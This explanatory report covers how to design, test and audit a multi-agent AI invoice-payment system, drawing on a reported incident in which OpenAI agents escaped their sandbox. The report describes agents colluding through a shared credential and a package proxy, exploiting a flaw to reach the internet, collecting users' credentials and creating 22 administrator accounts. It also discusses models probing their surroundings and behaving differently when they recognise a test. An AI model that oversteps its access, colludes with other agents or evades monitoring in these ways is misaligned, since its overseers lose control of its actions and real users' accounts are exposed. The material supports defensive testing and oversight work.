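### Did separation fail, or was it never there?

One interpretation is that separation cannot hold against capable agents. Cotra told Axios that concentrating only on securing the test environment is a "losing battle", because in six months much more capable agents with the same motives will search for whatever gaps remain. The events of early July support her view. OpenAI found the compromised service, restricted it and removed the shared credential, but agents were exchanging messages again within two days.

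Several specialists take the opposite view, that OpenAI never properly separated the agents. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, a security engineer's analysis, blames the basic design error of letting every isolated agent reach one shared component that had network access. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos argues that such a test needs an environment with no internet connection. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian news report, cites the researcher Martin Boone, who thought the incident looked like human error. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents did not need access to the package service's caching proxy.

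The second interpretation explains the messages better. The agents exchanged messages using access OpenAI had given them, first through a shared credential and later through their ordinary ability to install packages. A read-only store of approved packages would have removed the second channel. To reach the internet, the agents did need a vulnerability that nobody knew about, which supports Cotra's point that defenders cannot foresee every gap. But that vulnerability would not have given them internet access if the service had had no route to the internet. These agents never faced well-built separation, so the incident is not evidence of how capable agents would fare against it.

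Cotra's argument still matters to the invoice company, which cannot disconnect from the internet because it has to receive emails and send instructions to a bank. Any such connection may contain an unknown vulnerability. Gold (2026), in *What went wrong*, reports that a Georgetown University analyst suggested companies keep a manual way to cut off a model's network access during risky tests. The invoice company could do the same for the payer. OpenAI recommends layering several independent controls, so that an agent that finds a gap in one still has to get past the rest.

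OpenAI takes a position between the two. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was a failure of alignment (the models did not behave as their developers intended) as much as of security. During training, OpenAI had sometimes unintentionally rewarded models for probing the systems around them, and this became more common over one of the training runs.

The agents were also running with the reduced safeguards OpenAI uses for cybersecurity tests. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the same kind of test could produce less than a hundredth as many attempts to compromise infrastructure when a model had ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI measured this itself, but the result suggests that the invoice company should not expect its reader to behave like a model being tested for hacking ability. The invoice company should still remove any channel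 the reader doesn't need, since a malicious email could prompt the reader to misuse it.

### Permissions that grow over time

A system that starts with narrow permissions may not keep them. Suppose the reader stops working in March, and staff let the proposer read supplier emails until they can fix it. Nobody removes the permission afterwards. In June, somebody lets the proposer email suppliers about missing invoice numbers. The proposer can now read a stranger's instructions, look up confidential prices and send them to anyone. Each change solved a real problem, and a different person may have approved each one.

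If staff grant two temporary permissions a month and forget to remove a quarter of them, the system will have six extra permissions after a year. OpenAI's report describes the same danger in production systems, where several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can open a security gap. People often make such changes without knowing that they affect security.

A new permission can also increase the reach of agents that did not receive it. When the proposer gains the ability to send emails, any agent that can influence the proposer gains it too. Parisel therefore recommends repeating the least autonomy analysis whenever permissions, resources or approval rules change. The work grows quickly with the number of agents. Six components have 30 possible directions of influence between them, and adding the contact, records and enquiry agents makes nine components with 72.

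Agents may also collect permissions that staff never granted. One agent in the Hugging Face incident found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. When OpenAI cleaned up its own systems on 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. A review of the permissions staff had granted would have missed these credentials and accounts, so the company should also compare the current accounts on each service with its own records.

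Expiry dates are the simplest remedy. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials and least privilege for software accounts, as well as monitoring how those accounts behave. In Tallam's design, every permission has its own expiry time. The invoice company could make temporary permissions expire after a week unless a named person renews them. The proposer would then lose access to supplier emails a week after the reader failed, even if everyone had forgotten about the permission.

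The company can use the log to compare the permanent permissions each component holds with those it has used. A permission unused for 90 days is a good candidate for removal. Some removed permissions will turn out to be necessary, such as access to a folder that the proposer opens only when the accounts close at the end of the year. Staff therefore need a quick way to restore a single permission. Without one, they may respond to the first urgent failure by giving the component access to everything.

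## Testing the architecture before and after it is deployed

Jing's tests found faults that reviewing the design had missed, so the invoice company should try to break its system before letting it handle real money. The company needs a full copy of the system to test, with invented suppliers and a dummy bank, and it should decide what counts as a pass before each test. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency similarly advises using defined metrics for success when testing agents.

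The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of its scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only when the agent is first deployed. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then approve payments without setting off an alarm. Paying invoices is not low-risk, so the company has to show that its language models cannot make payments by themselves.

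### Try everything the permission table forbids

The permission table covers six components, eight kinds of record and bank transfers. Each component could try to read, append to, edit or delete each kind of record, and could also try to send a transfer. That makes 198 possible operations, of which the table permits 31. The system passes if it refuses the other 167 and carries out all 31. Without the second condition, a gate that refused everything would pass.

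A small program should make these attempts with each component's own login. Asking the reader to open the supplier file would be a poor test, because the model might decline even if it had access. The program should also try a login that doesn't belong to any component.

One attempt per operation is usually enough, because ordinary code returns the same result each time. The company should also withdraw a permission while a component is running and then try the operation again. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid.

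The agencies also recommend that agents have no write access to logs. The invoice components send their entries to a log service, and only that service can write to the file, so the program should check that no component can open the file directly.

### Break one component at a time

The tests the agencies recommend include *chaos testing*, which means causing failures on purpose to see how the rest of a system responds. The company can start by causing one failure in each part of the system, including the clerk.

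| Part | Fault to cause | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Return a form without an amount | No proposal; staff receive the email |
| Proposer | Send the same proposal twice | The company pays once |
| Policy gate | Stop it | No payments once existing approvals expire |
| Payer | Crash it just after it marks an approval as used | No second transfer; staff see the unmatched log entry |
| Monitor | Stop it, then make it hang | The gate holds every payment the monitor has not checked |
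| Adviser | Stop it | The clerk sees "no recommendation" |
| Log service | Stop it | The payer sends nothing |
| Clerk | Leave an alarm unanswered | The gate refuses the payment after the time limit |

The company should also test how quickly people respond, for example by raising an alarm on a Friday evening. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when an alert signals a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that OpenAI wants a training run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

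Restarting needs a test too. NIST and two American security agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should confirm that the monitors, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work before they restart any agents. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's new official term for AI.)

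### Insert payments that the company should refuse

The next test measures the monitor. Staff mix 100 duplicates and forgeries into the copy's ordinary traffic and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 90, the best estimate of its detection rate is 90%, but another 100 cases would probably give a slightly different number. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval,

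(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 90 out of 100, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. With 900 out of 1,000, it narrows to between 88% and 92%.

The pass condition should apply to the lower end of the interval. If the company requires a detection rate of 80%, a monitor that detects 90 out of 100 forgeries passes, but one that detects 85 fails because its interval starts at about 77%. The company should also count false alarms on the ordinary payments in the same test, since a monitor that flagged everything would detect every forgery.

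A different calculation applies when the company hopes to see no failures. Suppose testers send 300 hostile invoices through the whole system, and none causes a payment to an account outside the supplier file. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, so after 300 trials without a failure, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. One failure in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

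If the company has two monitors, it also has to count the cases that both miss. Suppose each monitor misses 100 of 1,000 inserted payments. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about 10. If they both miss 55, the correlation formula gives

*ρ* = (0.055 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

The 95% interval for the share of payments that both monitors miss is about 4.2% to 7.1%. If each monitor misses exactly 10%, the correlation between their misses is between about 0.36 and 0.68. A person should then read the 55 payments that both missed. If 40 of them are invoices for goods that never arrived, checking delivery records will help more than adding a third monitor that reads the same form.

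The American practices recommend that both people and AI systems attack the monitors, but advise using AI systems only where actions outside the test could not harm critical systems. The company's copy should therefore have no connection to the internet or the real bank.

### Why inserted cases may be easier than real ones

Staff can insert only the kinds of fraud they think of, and they will probably base many on frauds already caught. A thief can keep changing a forgery until it passes, so these tests may understate how much real fraud gets through. Anthropic's classifier, for example, missed 17% of real unauthorised actions but only 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data, although the two sets contained different kinds of action.

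Real use can also last much longer than a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. It reports that improving the model's results on the new tests also made its behaviour safer in use, and it advises that tests match real deployment in both the mix of cases and their length. For the invoice company, this means testing a three-week fraud, such as the change-of-account fraud, as well as forgeries that arrive in a single email.

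Inserted cases may also be too similar. Suppose staff make 100 forgeries from ten templates, and the monitor's errors on forgeries from the same template have a correlation of 0.5. By the effective-votes formula, each set of ten counts as about 1.8 independent cases, so the 100 count as about 18. If the monitor catches 90% of them, the interval is roughly 69% to 97%. Using 100 different forgeries would be better than making another 900 from the same templates.

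The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a component that runs on a language model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Giving invented suppliers names like "Test Company 1" makes recognition more likely. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI advises developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set a rate at which work must stop.

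Recorded incidents are more realistic, but there are few of them. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July attack on Hugging Face through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but one detection in one trial is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 5%, and OpenAI had expanded the system after learning about the attack.

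Random checks of real payments can't easily replace inserted cases, because missed frauds are rare. Suppose 10 of a day's 10,000 payments are harmful, and the monitor flags 9 of them along with 100 harmless ones. Only one of the 9,891 unflagged payments is harmful, so staff who checked 300 of those every day would find a missed fraud about once a month.

### Check the log and look for shared services

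To test the log, staff can send one euro from the company's account to another account it owns, without using the payer. They should also add a log entry for a payment that nobody made. The daily comparison with the bank statement should find both by the next working day. If it finds neither, the check may be running without comparing anything, which a week without alerts would not have revealed.

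The company then has to look for connections between components that should be separate. For each component, staff put a unique marker, such as a random 20-letter word, everywhere that component can write, including temporary folders and software caches. They then log in as each of the other components and search everything it can read. A system with six components has 30 writer-reader pairs to check. The system passes if the markers appear only where the permission table allows.

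This search would miss signals sent through timing, or through a fault that gives a component new access, so people still have to attack each shared service directly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends doing this for every service a model could reach during training, such as an internet cache. In the July incident, the agents communicated through a service of roughly this kind.

After launch, the company can place *canaries* in the live system, as the American agencies suggest. These are items that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, used to detect agents that have gained access they should not have. A false supplier record would work, provided the payer could never send money to it. If any component looked up that record, it would immediately trigger an alarm.

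### When a safeguard is worth its cost

A safeguard can pass all its tests and still have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. Shahriar and colleagues found in their survey that stronger protection consistently takes more time and tokens, and that no single type of defence does well on overhead, coverage, scale and resistance to attack at once. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing it monitors, and that stricter security for its research systems caused significant costs and delays.

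For the invoice company, the main costs are the clerk's time and the honest payments that it delays or refuses. A new safeguard is worth having if

*sL* > *atw* + *bc* + *r*.

On the left, *s* is the number of additional harmful payments the safeguard stops each day and *L* is the average loss from one. On the right, *a* is the number of additional alarms a day, *t* is the time each takes, and *w* is the cost of the clerk's time. The safeguard also affects *b* honest payments, at a cost of *c* each, and costs *r* a day to run.

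Suppose the company considers adding a second monitor that is as good as the first, with an alarm raised if either flags a payment. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the second monitor would flag 0.45 harmful payments a day that the first misses. If the clerk refuses 80% of these, *s* is 0.36. The second monitor would also raise about 50 more false alarms.

| Daily cost | Assumption | Euros |
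|---|---|---|
| Clerk's time | 50 alarms, 5 minutes each, 40 euros an hour | 167 |
| Delayed honest payments | 50 payments, 2 euros each | 100 |
| Running the monitor | | 10 |
| Total | | 277 |

The second monitor costs 277 euros a day and prevents 0.36 harmful payments a day, so it is worth its cost if the average harmful payment loses more than about 770 euros. If the average loss is 1,250 euros, the monitor would prevent 450 euros of losses a day and save 173 euros after its costs. But the clerk already needs nine hours a day for the first monitor's alarms, and the second would add about four more. Unless the company hires another clerk, the extra alarms will make the clerk worse at judging all of them.

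The company should measure what each safeguard adds to the existing system. A new check that stops only payments the gate already refuses has an *s* of zero, however high its detection rate.

An average loss is also a poor guide to rare disasters. If one fault could empty the bank account, the company should prevent it even if the average loss is smaller than the cost of prevention. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) proposes a framework from the Singapore government's technology agency that ranks controls in three levels and treats the most critical ones as mandatory. The limit on payments and the separation of the reader from the bank belong in the mandatory group.

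### Write the judgement as claims

Somebody has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use, and developers in safety-critical industries record that judgement in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the risk is not unacceptable, so people still have to decide how much risk to accept.

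A useful claim is specific enough to disprove. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists four claims that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI over four months. One is that models have not attempted to subvert safeguards during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would disprove that claim, whereas "the system is secure" would be much harder to test.

For the invoice company, the argument might look like this.

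| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of hostile invoices send money to an account outside the supplier file | No failures in 300 attacks; the system refused all 167 forbidden operations | Real attacks are no harder to stop than the test ones |
| The monitor flags at least 83% of harmful payments | 90 flagged out of 100 | The cases were independent and typical |
| The clerk refuses at least 66% of the harmful payments that the monitor flags | 40 refused out of 50 planted cases | The number of alarms stays within the clerk's limit |
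| Staff learn of any unlogged transfer by the next working day | The comparison found every planted transfer | The bank statement is complete |

Multiplying the rates in the second and third claims gives an estimate of how many harmful payments the company will still make. The measured rates suggest that it will stop 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of them and pay about 2.8 of the 10 each day. At the lower ends of the intervals, it would stop 0.83 × 0.66 = 55% and pay about 4.5, losing some 5,600 euros a day if each payment loses 1,250. The manager who approves the system should see both estimates.

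OpenAI has begun to move towards arguments of this kind. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration because AI systems gain new and complex behaviour as they improve, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only training, not deployment, so the invoice company can follow their structure but needs its own evidence.

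The approval process is worth borrowing. IT之家 reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and that any of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI also includes dissents and *pre-mortems*, in which people imagine that a project has failed and list the likely reasons. At the invoice company, at least one person with a veto should have had no part in building the system.

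The hardest assumption to defend is that the argument covers every important risk. Khoo and colleagues recommend a risk register that traces each risk to its source and links it to controls. One test they suggest for including a risk is whether research or an industry case supports it. This keeps the list manageable but could exclude a failure that nobody has seen yet. thezvi similarly doubts that following all of OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The problem is smaller for the invoice company because even an unforeseen failure in the reader has to get past the payer, which is ordinary code that performs one action, and the gate, which limits each payment.

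### Changes that require another test

The results apply only to the system that the company tested. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends evaluating agents continuously and under changing conditions, including changes to models, tools and access to resources.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model | Inserted cases, joint misses and hostile invoices |
| A new tool | The permission table with a new column, hostile invoices and the tool's own failure |
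| A new shared service | The marker search, direct attacks on the service and a test with it switched off |

Changing the model in one component can affect the results of another. If the company switches the proposer to the same model as the verifier, the unchanged verifier may start to miss the proposer's errors. Some suppliers also update their models without changing the name, so the company should use a fixed version where it can and rerun a small set of inserted cases every week.

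A new system should also start with less freedom than it will eventually have. The agencies recommend phased deployment, in which the operator uses continuing tests to decide when to expand or reduce the agents' access. For example, every payment could need the clerk's approval in the first month, and after that only payments that exceed 200 euros or trigger an alarm.

Failed attempts are useful evidence during this period. thezvi argues that an attempt by a misaligned model should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. If the proposer asks for the supplier file three times in a week, staff should find out why, even though the system refused each time. The American definition of an incident excludes actions that the operator or an attacker instructed, so the company also needs to count attempts that began with a malicious email.

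If a new version fails after launch, staff should be able to restore the old one within minutes. They also need to find the work the faulty version has already done. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output. Because each entry in the invoice log records the reader's version, the company can list every form the faulty reader filled in and check the payments that followed.
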